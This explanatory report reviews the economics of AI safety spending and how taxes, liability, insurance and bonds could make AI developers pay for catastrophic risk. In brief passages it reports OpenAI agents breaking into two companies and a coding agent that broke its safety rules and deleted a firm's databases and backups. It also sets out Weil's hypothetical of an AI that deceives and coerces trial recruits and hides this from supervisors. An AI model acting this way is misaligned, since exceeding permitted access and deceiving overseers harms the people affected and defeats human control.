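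Other precise-looking figures are assumptions. Gan's economic model starts with a developer that puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) presents a sample disclosure with 64 percent for capability research, 4 percent for other research and 4 percent for filters against misuse. The sample illustrates the paper's proposal that companies should regularly disclose how they use computing power and let an independent auditor verify the disclosures.

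An auditor would need a definition of capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer one in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, but think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They would rather count some harmless work as capability than let companies relabel capability work as safety. This makes sense for a rule that limits capability research, but it would make the measured safety share too low.

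### The claim of "tens to hundreds of times"

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel describe a larger imbalance. In the abstract of their 2026 article, they claim that AI companies invest "tens to hundreds of times" more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. The abstract doesn't include a source or define either kind of spending. In the abstract of a 2025 draft, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), they call safety investment "anemic" but give no ratio. Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, mentions no figure either, and reports that they concede in it that precise metrics for safety investment "remain an evolving challenge". Without a source, the ratio is best treated as a rough guess.

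Eyal-Cohen and Arbel could still be right about the order of magnitude. Anthropic's ratio of 16 to 1 is near the bottom of their range, and other developers may spend a smaller share on safety, since Anthropic presents itself as the safety-first company. A ratio in the hundreds would require safety's share to be below 1 percent.

If safety spending is defined narrowly as the cost of testing models, training would cost between 100 and 1,000 times as much as safety. In a comment on the blog Strange Loop Canon, one writer estimated that safety testing might add 0.1 percent to the cost of training a model. People at AI companies suggested 1 percent after allowing for staff, complexity and delay.

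A broad definition of capability spending also inflates the ratio. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Counting all of that as capability spending would be a mistake, because the company can use the same chips to serve customers or do safety research.

### How much should society spend?

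The economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate the right amount to spend on AI safety from the value of the lives at stake. US agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million when they write safety rules, based on what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

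Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk would be worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). For comparison, the country gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent, though Jones does not claim that this was the right amount.

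The next step is to decide how much risk money can remove. In Jones's baseline case, half the risk will remain whatever anyone spends. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, a second year's GDP would eliminate half of what was left, and so on. If society spends a share s of GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(10s)

Society should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. Jones writes this condition as

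s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the remaining risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so V is about 180. If δ is 1 percent and η is a cautious 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so society should spend about that share of GDP.

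In the full model, η changes with spending. V starts at about 120, because people will have fewer years left when the danger arrives and because Jones discounts the future. The model's solution is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

This answer fails a simple check in dollars. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. Society would be spending more to remove a third of the risk than the roughly $100,000 per person that removing all of it would be worth.

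The problem is that Jones's risk formula includes ten years of spending, while the condition for the best share weighs the benefit against only one year of lost consumption. When all ten years count, the first dollars spent in the baseline case reduce the risk by 0.35 percentage points for each year's worth of GDP spent. At that rate, $85,000 buys a benefit of about $35,000, or 41 cents per dollar, so the best amount to spend is zero.

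The table gives Jones's results for different inputs, followed by the benefit of the first dollar when all ten years of spending count. Spending anything is worthwhile only if that benefit exceeds $1.

| Change from the baseline | Jones's best share of GDP per year | Benefit of the first dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | $0.41 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.20 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% | $0.82 |
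| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | $0.16 |
| Spending can remove up to 80% of the risk | 20.8% | $0.65 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | $0.13 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | $0.95 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | $0.20 |
| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% | $1.22 |

The benefit of the first dollar depends most on how effective spending is. It is seven times as large if spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 20 percent. Jones has no direct evidence for this percentage and considers values from 0 to 99 percent.

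Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the simulations, it was nothing. In about 65 percent, it was at least 1 percent of GDP, which is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). These simulations use the same condition, so they also overstate the case for spending.

A strong case remains if the risk is higher. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, with the other baseline inputs unchanged, the first dollar spent brings a benefit of about $2. The best level of spending is then roughly 8 percent of GDP a year, even when all ten years of spending count. The first dollar breaks even at a risk of about 2.5 percent.

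These calculations leave out the value of future generations, except in the last row of the table. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes, without relying on the interests of people in the distant future. Jones estimates the share of GDP that society as a whole should spend, but not how much of that developers should pay.

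### What would prove underinvestment

A ratio of 16 to 1 does not by itself show that Anthropic spends too little on safety. As the company points out, safety research usually needs less computing power than training large models. The ratio would also rise if Anthropic doubled the size of its training runs and kept the same safety programme, although larger models might need more safety work.

Gan cites a call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Such a target is easy to understand, but meeting it would not prove that a company was careful, since it could waste the money on useless tests. Nor would it show whether the last dollar spent did any good, or whether the next one would.

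Better evidence would be a specific safety measure that no developer buys even though it is worth more to society than it costs. Suppose an extra security test costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by half a percentage point. The test is worth $5 million to society. A developer that would bear a tenth of the damage saves only $500,000 by running it, and might gain another $500,000 from customers who value security. That total is less than the test costs, so the developer skips it and society misses a net gain of $3 million.

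If the same test cost $6 million, skipping it would be the right choice, however little the developer spent on safety overall. If it cost $800,000, the developer would run it without any government pressure. A measure therefore reveals underinvestment when

benefit to the developer < cost < benefit to everyone

and no developer pays for it.

Real cases are harder to judge. OpenAI's superalignment team wanted more computing power than it got, but most research teams want more resources, and the request doesn't show what the team's research would have been worth. The company's new monitoring is a more promising example. Xataka reports that OpenAI now requires it for some kinds of training and testing of its most capable models. OpenAI evidently thinks the protection is worth a 20 percent overhead, and it might have been worth that before the break-ins too. But the break-ins also gave OpenAI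 new information about the danger, so it may have underestimated the risk before, which is a different failure from ignoring harm to outsiders.

Gan's model shows how strong the case for more safety research could be if that research works well. In one scenario, the developer shifts computing power from customers to safety research, more of it early than late. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the period of rapid AI progress, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 25 to 14 percent. Almost any reasonable value placed on avoiding a catastrophe would justify that loss. However, the scenario relies on judgments rather than measurements of the risk and of how well safety research works.

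Even a tiny reduction in extinction risk can justify a large expense. At $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A $1 billion safety programme would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million. In Jones's baseline case, $1 billion lowers it by only about 1 in 9 million, which is not enough. The next $1 billion could be much more effective, because researchers can start with the most promising work. However, no experiment could detect such a small change in risk.

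## Charging developers for harm after it occurs

Under an ex-post tax, the government has to measure the harm an AI system has done but does not have to predict it. The developer makes the prediction because it will have to pay the tax, and it usually knows its own model better than any official does.

Suppose a new model has a 1 percent chance of enabling a cyberattack that would do $1 billion of damage. A tax equal to the damage would cost the developer $10 million on average. If $2 million of extra testing would lower the chance to 0.7 percent, the expected tax would fall by $3 million, so the developer would save money by testing. The regulator doesn't need to know either percentage or that the tests exist.

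Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a developer can release an algorithm to everyone, try it on a limited group of users first, or withdraw it. If the algorithm turns out to cost each of N households an amount e², the developer owes a tax of N × e². As long as the developer and society agree about the odds, the developer makes the socially best choice at every stage, including how many people to test on. (A developer that underestimates the risk will expect too small a bill.)

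The proof also relies on the developer charging customers the full value they get from the algorithm. Choi and colleagues instead assume that customers keep part of that value, which is why they find that a lone developer can become too cautious if it must pay for all the damage.

Legal liability can put the same price on risk. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) favours strict liability for advanced AI, because a company that can escape payment by following standard practice has no reason to look for safer methods. A tax works best for carbon dioxide, he argues, because the damage per tonne is fairly well known but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station.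 He expects harm from AI to be easier to trace than the risk is to measure, which favours charging afterwards.

### Paying the state or paying the victims

A developer has the same reason to be careful whether it pays a tax to the government or the same sum in damages to the victims, but the choice affects how victims behave. A hospital that can sue has a reason to report a cyberattack and collect evidence, whereas a tax office must find out about the attack some other way. But a hospital that expects full compensation has less reason to secure its own network. Under a tax, it still has that reason because it bears its own loss, though it gets little back. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the government shares the revenue among all households.

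A tax could also cover harms that courts do not compensate. Weil doubts that anyone could win damages for AI-generated disinformation or election interference. A tax could in principle cover both, but an official would have to put a monetary value on the harm from a distorted election. If a government used both a tax and liability, it would need to subtract any damages from the tax, or the developer would pay twice for the same harm.

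### When the developer cannot pay

Limited liability means a company and its owners can lose no more than the company's assets. Suppose a developer has assets of $500 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. A $10 billion precaution would halve that chance.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster | 1% | 0.5% | |
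| Expected harm to society | $50 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Developer's expected payment | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

The precaution is worth $25 billion to society, but it saves the developer only $2.5 billion, so the developer doesn't take it. A higher tax rate would not change that decision, because the company loses the same $500 billion whether the bill is $5 trillion or $50 trillion. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had at least $2 trillion in assets. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026. The company's shares were worth far more than that, but they would lose much of their value in the disaster that led to the bill.

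Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". The economist Steven Shavell (1986) modelled how such a defendant behaves in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident and L the harm. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)L. A company that cares only about its average profit, and whose assets y are less than L, minimises x + p(x)y. It acts as if the harm could never exceed its assets, and if y is small enough, it takes no care at all.

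The developer will also do things that it should not do even with precautions. If the AI system in the example would earn $20 billion and benefit nobody else, society would be better off without it, because the harm and the precaution together cost $35 billion. The developer would still release the system, because it expects to pay only $5 billion.

Shavell found that when injurers cannot pay for all the harm they cause, negligence gives them a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does. If a court regards the $10 billion precaution as reasonable care, a developer that takes it owes nothing after a disaster, so it saves all of its expected payment instead of half. It would then take the precaution if it had at least $1 trillion in assets, rather than $2 trillion. But the court must know which precautions are reasonable, and charging for harm was appealing in large part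 because it avoided that question.

### Reaching lenders and shareholders

One response is to make lenders, parent companies or business partners pay the damages that a firm cannot. The economist Jean Tirole studies such rules in *From Pigou to Extended Liability* (2009). He starts from what he calls the "delegation principle". If a lender knows more about a firm than the state does, the state can charge the lender for the harm and leave it to write a contract that keeps the firm careful. If the lender knows no more than the state, the charge raises money but does not make anyone safer.

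Even a well-informed lender should sometimes pay less than the full harm. The firm has to compensate its lender for the risk, so financing becomes more expensive and some worthwhile firms cannot get it. Tirole finds that liability should extend further when the firm's finances are stronger. He also cites an earlier result by Rohan Pitchford, in which the lender recovers its expected costs by charging more in years when nothing goes wrong. The borrower then keeps less of the profit from staying safe and has less reason to be careful.

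The more serious difficulty for AI is that the guarantor may be in trouble too. Tirole considers a group of firms that monitor one another and argues that when some fail, the survivors should pay part of the cost if they tend to be healthy at such times. If they tend to be struggling too, the state should support them instead. An AI disaster looks like the second case. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, expects a catastrophe to drive investors and customers away from the whole industry.

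Shareholders are another possible source of money, because courts occasionally "pierce the corporate veil" and make a company's owners pay its debts. This is most useful against a parent company that uses a subsidiary to avoid liability. Tirole cites Ringleb and Wiggins, who found that the number of small corporations rose substantially after new liability laws, apparently because firms moved dangerous work into companies with few assets. A large AI developer could do the same by training its riskiest models in a separate company.

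Liability for ordinary shareholders is harder to justify. Shavell's condition requires the people who pay to have money at stake and control over what the company does. In the $500 billion example, shareholders would have to put up another $1.5 trillion of their own before the precaution was worth buying. Many would sell their shares to someone a court could not reach. Those who stayed might have little say in the company. Zvi concludes from Anthropic's filing that its founders will largely run it through a special share. Founders have the control Shavell requires, but they do not have trillions of dollars to put at stake.

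### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, while they can still pay. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages (a sum on top of compensation) for the larger risk.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives another $20 million.

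That charge is large enough only if a risky system is almost certain to produce a near miss. If 1 in 10 such systems did, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the court would have to multiply the award by ten. The developer with $500 billion in assets creates an expected harm of $50 billion, and ten times that is everything it owns. If near misses were any rarer, the developer would again be unable to pay enough.

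Near misses do happen, as when OpenAI's agents broke into two other companies in July 2026 and did little enough damage that OpenAI could pay for it. But some catastrophes may come without warning, and Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his proposal would not deter those. Companies might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing incidents without reducing the large risk. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil conceded this and suggested that awards should depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm also reduces the catastrophic risk. The size of that reduction would be very hard to prove in court.

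US law is a further obstacle, because courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and are wary of awards that are a high multiple of the compensation. In the drug trial the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change the rule. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, replies that the change would affect all of injury law and might be unconstitutional. Trout also expects juries' estimates of catastrophic risk to vary so much that developers "might find powerful legal teams to be a safer investment" than safety.

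Weil answers that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least sees how a particular system failed. He is right that a jury has more evidence than a regulator had before release. Still, his proposal requires someone in government to assign a probability to catastrophe, which an ordinary ex-post tax does not.

### Compulsory insurance and bonds

A developer that had to insure against the full $5 trillion would pay for the risk in advance. A fair premium would be $50 billion without the $10 billion precaution and $25 billion with it, so the developer would buy the precaution and save $15 billion. It would also have to abandon any system that earned less than the combined cost of the premium and the precaution.

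The government would have to make this insurance compulsory. Nine-tenths of the premium would cover harm that the developer could not have paid for, so a company interested only in its average profit would not buy the policy voluntarily. Weil would require more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could not release a system unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough capital.

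Shavell objects that the scheme works only if insurers can see how careful the developer is. If they cannot, the premium is the same whether or not the developer takes a precaution. The developer then has no reason to take it, and no longer has its own $500 billion at risk. Compulsory insurance can therefore make a company less careful than it would be with no insurance. An insurer can easily check whether a factory has sprinklers, but much of AI safety depends on judgment and conduct inside the company, which are harder to check.

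A government could cap liability to make insurance easier to find. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did this for nuclear power by requiring operators to insure up to a limit, with the public bearing most of the risk beyond it. Weil opposes copying it for AI because the harm above the cap is the harm developers already neglect. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody can write rules that would do the same for AI systems of any level of capability.

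With a bond, the developer hands over money in advance and gets it back if no harm occurs by an agreed date. Tirole notes that US regulators already require financial guarantees from operators of landfills, oil tankers, mines and nuclear power stations. Firms can provide these through insurance, bank letters of credit or escrow accounts (money held by a third party). A bond stops a company from paying out its cash to shareholders before victims can claim compensation, but it doesn't add to the company's assets. A developer with $500 billion cannot post a $5 trillion bond, and if it posts all $500 billion, it has no more to lose than it did without the bond.

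Requiring a bond as large as the worst possible harm would also shut out companies that should be allowed to operate. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. A firm willing to pay $100,000 for the risk should be able to run the plant, but a rule that operators must have $2 million in assets could exclude it. A large bond for AI would likewise favour the richest developers, whether or not they were the safest. Locking up $100 billion that could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere would also cost $5 billion a year.

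### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

No insurer sells anything close to the cover that these proposals need. In October 2025, OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. A year later, Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reported that Munich Re, a company that insures other insurers, offered up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers wanted billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that no such cover existed.

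Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole industry might not be able to either, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Thousands of businesses may rely on the same model, so one fault could hurt all of them. In November 2025, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had by then asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some corporate policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any claim resulting from any use of AI.

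In January 2026, the organisation that writes standard policy forms for much of the US market released its first exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from the technology, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By mid-year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it, and few insurers had used one. In October, the broker Marsh said it would advise clients to leave insurers that imposed exclusions.

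By contrast, leading cyber insurers now state in writing that they cover security failures caused by AI. However, a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the insurer Cowbell plans to start selling a policy in January 2027 for small businesses that use AI agents.

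Most of these policies and exclusions apply to businesses that use AI, not the companies that develop it. They affect developers indirectly, since a customer without insurance will want the developer to accept more of the risk. For now, insurance provides only a weak incentive to reduce risk. PYMNTS reports that AIUC estimates more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI is in ordinary policies that do not mention it, and an insurer that has not priced a risk cannot offer a discount for reducing it. AIUC sells AI insurance and benefits from alarm about gaps in coverage, but Aon gives a similar figure.

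Specialist policies are more promising. Insurers often test a model in simulations before they cover it, which gives them some of the knowledge about care that Shavell's argument depends on. Requiring tens of millions of dollars of cover might therefore be workable today and could make ordinary accidents rarer, though requiring trillions would amount to a ban.

### Who caused the harm?

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS Software's production databases and backups in nine seconds. The agent broke its safety rules, but it could do so only because it had access to a digital key with too many permissions. The developer of the underlying model, the maker of the coding tool and PocketOS itself might each have prevented the loss, so it is unclear who should be held responsible. Infosecurity Magazine raises this problem for insurance, and a tax collector would face it too.

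Dividing the cost of harm among the parties that could prevent it weakens each one's incentive to do so. Suppose a developer and its customer can each take a precaution that costs $600,000 and lowers the expected damage by $1 million. If each pays half the damage, neither will act, because the precaution would save each of them only $500,000. If each pays the full damage, both will act. A tax can charge both in full because the government may collect more than the harm. Compensation paid to victims cannot easily do this, since a victim who received double the loss might welcome an accident.

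Trout would make developers alone liable, on the grounds that they can usually prevent harm most cheaply. This would avoid arguments over how to divide liability and give victims a defendant with money. But it would leave a company like PocketOS with less reason to restrict what its agents can do.

Sometimes nobody can identify the model used in an attack. A criminal can use several models, or run a modified copy of a freely downloadable one on a private computer. If investigators trace only one attack in four, a developer expects to pay for a quarter of the damage its models cause. The government could compensate by multiplying each bill by four, but the developer's assets would then run out sooner. A company with $500 billion could pay for $200 billion of harm, but not the $800 billion it would be charged under this rule.

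Other harms have a known cause that is too remote for a court to impose liability. In a hypothetical from Weil, Meta releases a model openly, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something dangerous. Meta contributed to the harm, but no court would make it pay. The race between developers works largely through this kind of pressure, so liability would miss much of the harm racing causes.

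### Harm that leaves no court to collect

Some catastrophes would destroy the institutions that are supposed to collect a tax or penalty. Weil's proposal for near misses is partly a response to this problem, because a court cannot enforce a judgment if the legal system has stopped functioning. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect the tax or receive compensation. A developer weighing that risk would already count the loss of its own business and its employees' lives, so the threat of a tax would give it no further reason to be careful.

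Governments often step in when private insurers cannot cover a risk, as the United States did for terrorism, but Trout points out that a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. He proposes a compulsory state insurance scheme in which developers pay a fee, based on the estimated risk, each time they train a large model. The government would collect the money before a catastrophe, while developers could still pay, but it would have to estimate the risk first.

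## Taxing expected risk before harm occurs

Trout's insurance fee is a form of ex-ante tax. The tax equals the probability of harm, p, multiplied by the damage that would fall on outsiders, D:

tax = p × D

Suppose a developer's systems have a 0.1 percent chance each year of doing $2 trillion of harm to outsiders. A tax equal to the expected harm would be $2 billion a year. A safety measure that costs $0.5 billion a year and halves the risk would cut the tax by $1 billion, so the developer would buy it.

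Under an ex-post tax, a developer with $500 billion in assets would save only $0.25 billion a year by buying the measure, because it could not pay the full $2 trillion. If courts would still take the $500 billion after a disaster, D in the ex-ante tax should be the remaining $1.5 trillion.

The weakness of the tax is that the regulator has to estimate p. The table shows what happens when the true risk is 0.1 percent and the regulator's estimate is too low, correct or too high.

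| Regulator's estimate of the yearly risk | Tax without the measure | Tax with the measure | Saving | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | No |
| 0.1% | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| 1% | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | Yes |

In the first row, the developer does not adopt a measure that would have prevented $1 billion of expected harm for $500 million. The regulator could have been wrong by a factor of two without changing that decision, but not by a factor of ten. In the last row, the developer rightly adopts the measure but would make wrong choices about others. It would pay up to $10 billion for the same $1 billion reduction in expected harm. It would also shut down a system that earned $8 billion a year, because the measure and the remaining tax together cost $10.5 billion, although the expected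 harm with the measure is only $1 billion.

The regulator also has to lower the tax when the developer takes a precaution. If it estimates the risk correctly but doesn't know about the safety measure, or doubts that it works, the tax stays at $2 billion and the developer saves nothing. A regulator that misjudges the total risk can still estimate the reduction correctly. If it believed that the measure lowered the risk from 0.3 to 0.25 percent, the developer would again save $1 billion. The size of the reduction matters for how safely the developer runs the system, but the total still matters for whether it should run the system at all.

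### When the tax leads to the best outcome

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, shows when a tax on expected harm achieves the social optimum. In the model, researchers can improve two rival technologies, A and B, either of which may turn out to be harmful. Firms, some better suited to A and others to B, then choose which to use. Without regulation, nobody takes the harm into account.

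Gans proves that the government can correct both choices by charging the providers of each technology its expected harm in each sector. Firms then adopt the right technology, and researchers, who earn their money from those firms, work on the right one without the government directing them. For the proof, Gans makes an assumption about how research effort turns into results that removes researchers' separate tendency to crowd into whichever technology is ahead.

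The tax must also cover technologies that nobody has yet shown to be harmful. Gans doubts that this is politically practical, and also considers a tax that begins only once there is evidence of harm. An example shows the problem with waiting. Suppose technology A, when used by the firm it suits best, is worth 20 and is known to cause 15 of harm. Technology B is newer. When used by the firm it suits best, it is worth 10 and has a 40 percent chance of causing 15 of harm, so its expected harm is 6. Firms are spread evenly between these two extremes, and a technology that suits a firm half as well produces half the value and half the harm. The table applies Gans's model to these numbers.

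| Policy | Value of A after any charge | Value of B after any charge | Share of firms that use A | Average net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 20 | 10 | 67% | 3.33 |
| Tax on the expected harm of both | 5 | 4 | 56% | 3.39 |
| Tax on proven harm only | 5 | 10 | 33% | 3.17 |
| Liability, capped at what the technology is worth | 5 | 6 | 45% | 3.34 |

Taxing only proven harm is worse here than no tax, because it pushes firms from a known danger to one that nobody has measured. If the government cannot tax B, it should tax A at less than its full harm. By Gans's formula, the best rate for A is 7.5 instead of 15, which brings the share back to 56 percent. The full tax is more useful when researchers have failed to improve A. If A were worth only 10, the tax would stop firms from using a technology that causes 15 in harm.

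Gans ranks the policies by their results. Banning research on a technology that has proved harmful is worse than banning its use. A tax on proven harm does at least as well as a ban on use, and liability does at least as well as that tax. Liability has an advantage because firms that expect to pay for harm will take B's 40 percent risk into account before the government has any evidence.

This ranking is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. In the example, a firm that used B could pay 10 of the 15 it owed, whereas a developer with $500 billion could pay only a quarter of a $2 trillion loss. Liability loses most of its deterrent effect in that case, but a tax collected in advance does not. Gans also finds a stronger case for prohibition when the harm exceeds the value of even the improved technology.

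### Taxing a technology while its dangers are still unknown

A regulator can revise its estimate of the risk over time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how a tax on using a technology should change as people learn whether it is dangerous. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, and some sectors would then be unable to give it up. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

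For each sector, the best yearly tax has three parts:

tax = (chance of a disaster this year) × (chance that the sector cannot switch back) × (present value of the damage that its firms would not bear)

The chance of a disaster this year is the probability that the technology is dangerous, multiplied by the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology causes a disaster. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous, which lowers the tax. But the potential damage grows as the technology becomes more powerful, which raises the tax. The yearly disaster rate for a dangerous technology also determines how fast people learn whether the technology is dangerous. The tax eventually falls to zero only if that rate is higher than the technology's growth rate.

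Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20 percent probability that the technology is dangerous, a 5 percent yearly rate of disaster if it is, and a 50 percent chance that a sector cannot switch back. They discount the future at 4 percent a year. Consider a sector where a disaster would do damage worth four times its output every year, and firms would bear half of that. If the technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, the damage that firms would not bear has a present value of 2/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 143 times a year's output. The first year's tax is then

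0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 143 = 0.71

or 71 percent of the sector's output. No firm would pay that, because at the start the old technology is just as good. The tax is meant to make this sector wait. By the same formula it falls to 30 percent of output after 20 years without a disaster and to 12 percent after 40 years. By then the new technology is about 27 percent more productive than the old one, and firms in the sector finally switch.

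The new technology should spread slowly at first and faster later. In this illustration, it should take about 40 years to reach every sector if it grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. The longer rollout makes sense because faster growth makes the technology more damaging, and a short delay gives up only a small part of its benefits when those future benefits are very large. This result depends on the damage exceeding the technology's output. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

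The formula is very sensitive to the growth forecast. If forecast growth is 3.8 percent, the first year's tax in the example rises from 71 to 500 percent of output, because the formula divides by the small gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. Nobody can forecast AI's effect on growth to within a percentage point, so the model is better evidence for the direction a tax should move than for its size. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution and stress the huge uncertainty about the values they use.

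They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. Gans assumes instead that only use reveals harm. If he is right, a tax that stops all use of a technology also prevents people from finding out whether it is safe. Each assumption fits some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test, before any customer had bought the agents, but the effect of AI on schoolchildren will only become clear once schools use it.

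A separate tax for each sector would require detailed knowledge of the damage in each one. A single rate is simpler, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Sectors whose own firms have the least to lose will always adopt it first, even if they do the most harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

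For such cases, Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors can use the technology freely and high-risk sectors must wait until a set date. In the model, some version of this rule always improves on having no regulation, and a sandbox combined with a single tax rate is better than either alone. The regulator would still need to know roughly which uses are dangerous. They consider this realistic and point to the European Union's AI Act, which has stricter rules for uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

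### What the tax collector can measure

Expected harm cannot be measured directly, so a tax on it must use a measurable proxy as its base. The choice of base determines what developers will do to lower their bills. Faivre and Cen give an example from data centres. Taxing the electricity they use encourages them to use less, while taxing the capacity they reserve encourages them to make their demand more predictable.

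If the government taxes a proxy for risk, developers will reduce the proxy for as long as that costs less than the tax. A precaution that reduces the risk but leaves the proxy unchanged does not lower their tax.

Suppose the developer with $2 billion of expected harm spends $10 billion a year on training compute and earns $20 billion from customers. It is again considering the safety measure that halves the risk and costs $0.5 billion, of which $0.2 billion is extra training compute. The government can raise $2 billion from the developer in several ways.

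| Tax base | How the government raises $2 billion | Tax saved by the safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Audited risk score | Charges the auditor's estimate of expected harm | $1 billion if the auditor gives full credit, otherwise less |
| Capability evaluations | Sets a fee according to test results | Nothing, unless the model does worse on the tests |
| Training compute | Takes 20% of $10 billion | Minus $0.04 billion (the tax rises) |
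| Tokens sold | Adds 10% to $20 billion of sales | Nothing |
| Revenue | Takes 10% of $20 billion | Nothing |
| Revenue × misalignment score | Takes 10% of $20 billion, for a score of 0.1 | $1 billion if the score halves, otherwise less |

Only the first and last taxes give the developer a clear reason to buy the measure. The others may reduce risk by shrinking the industry, but they do not make the remaining industry safer.

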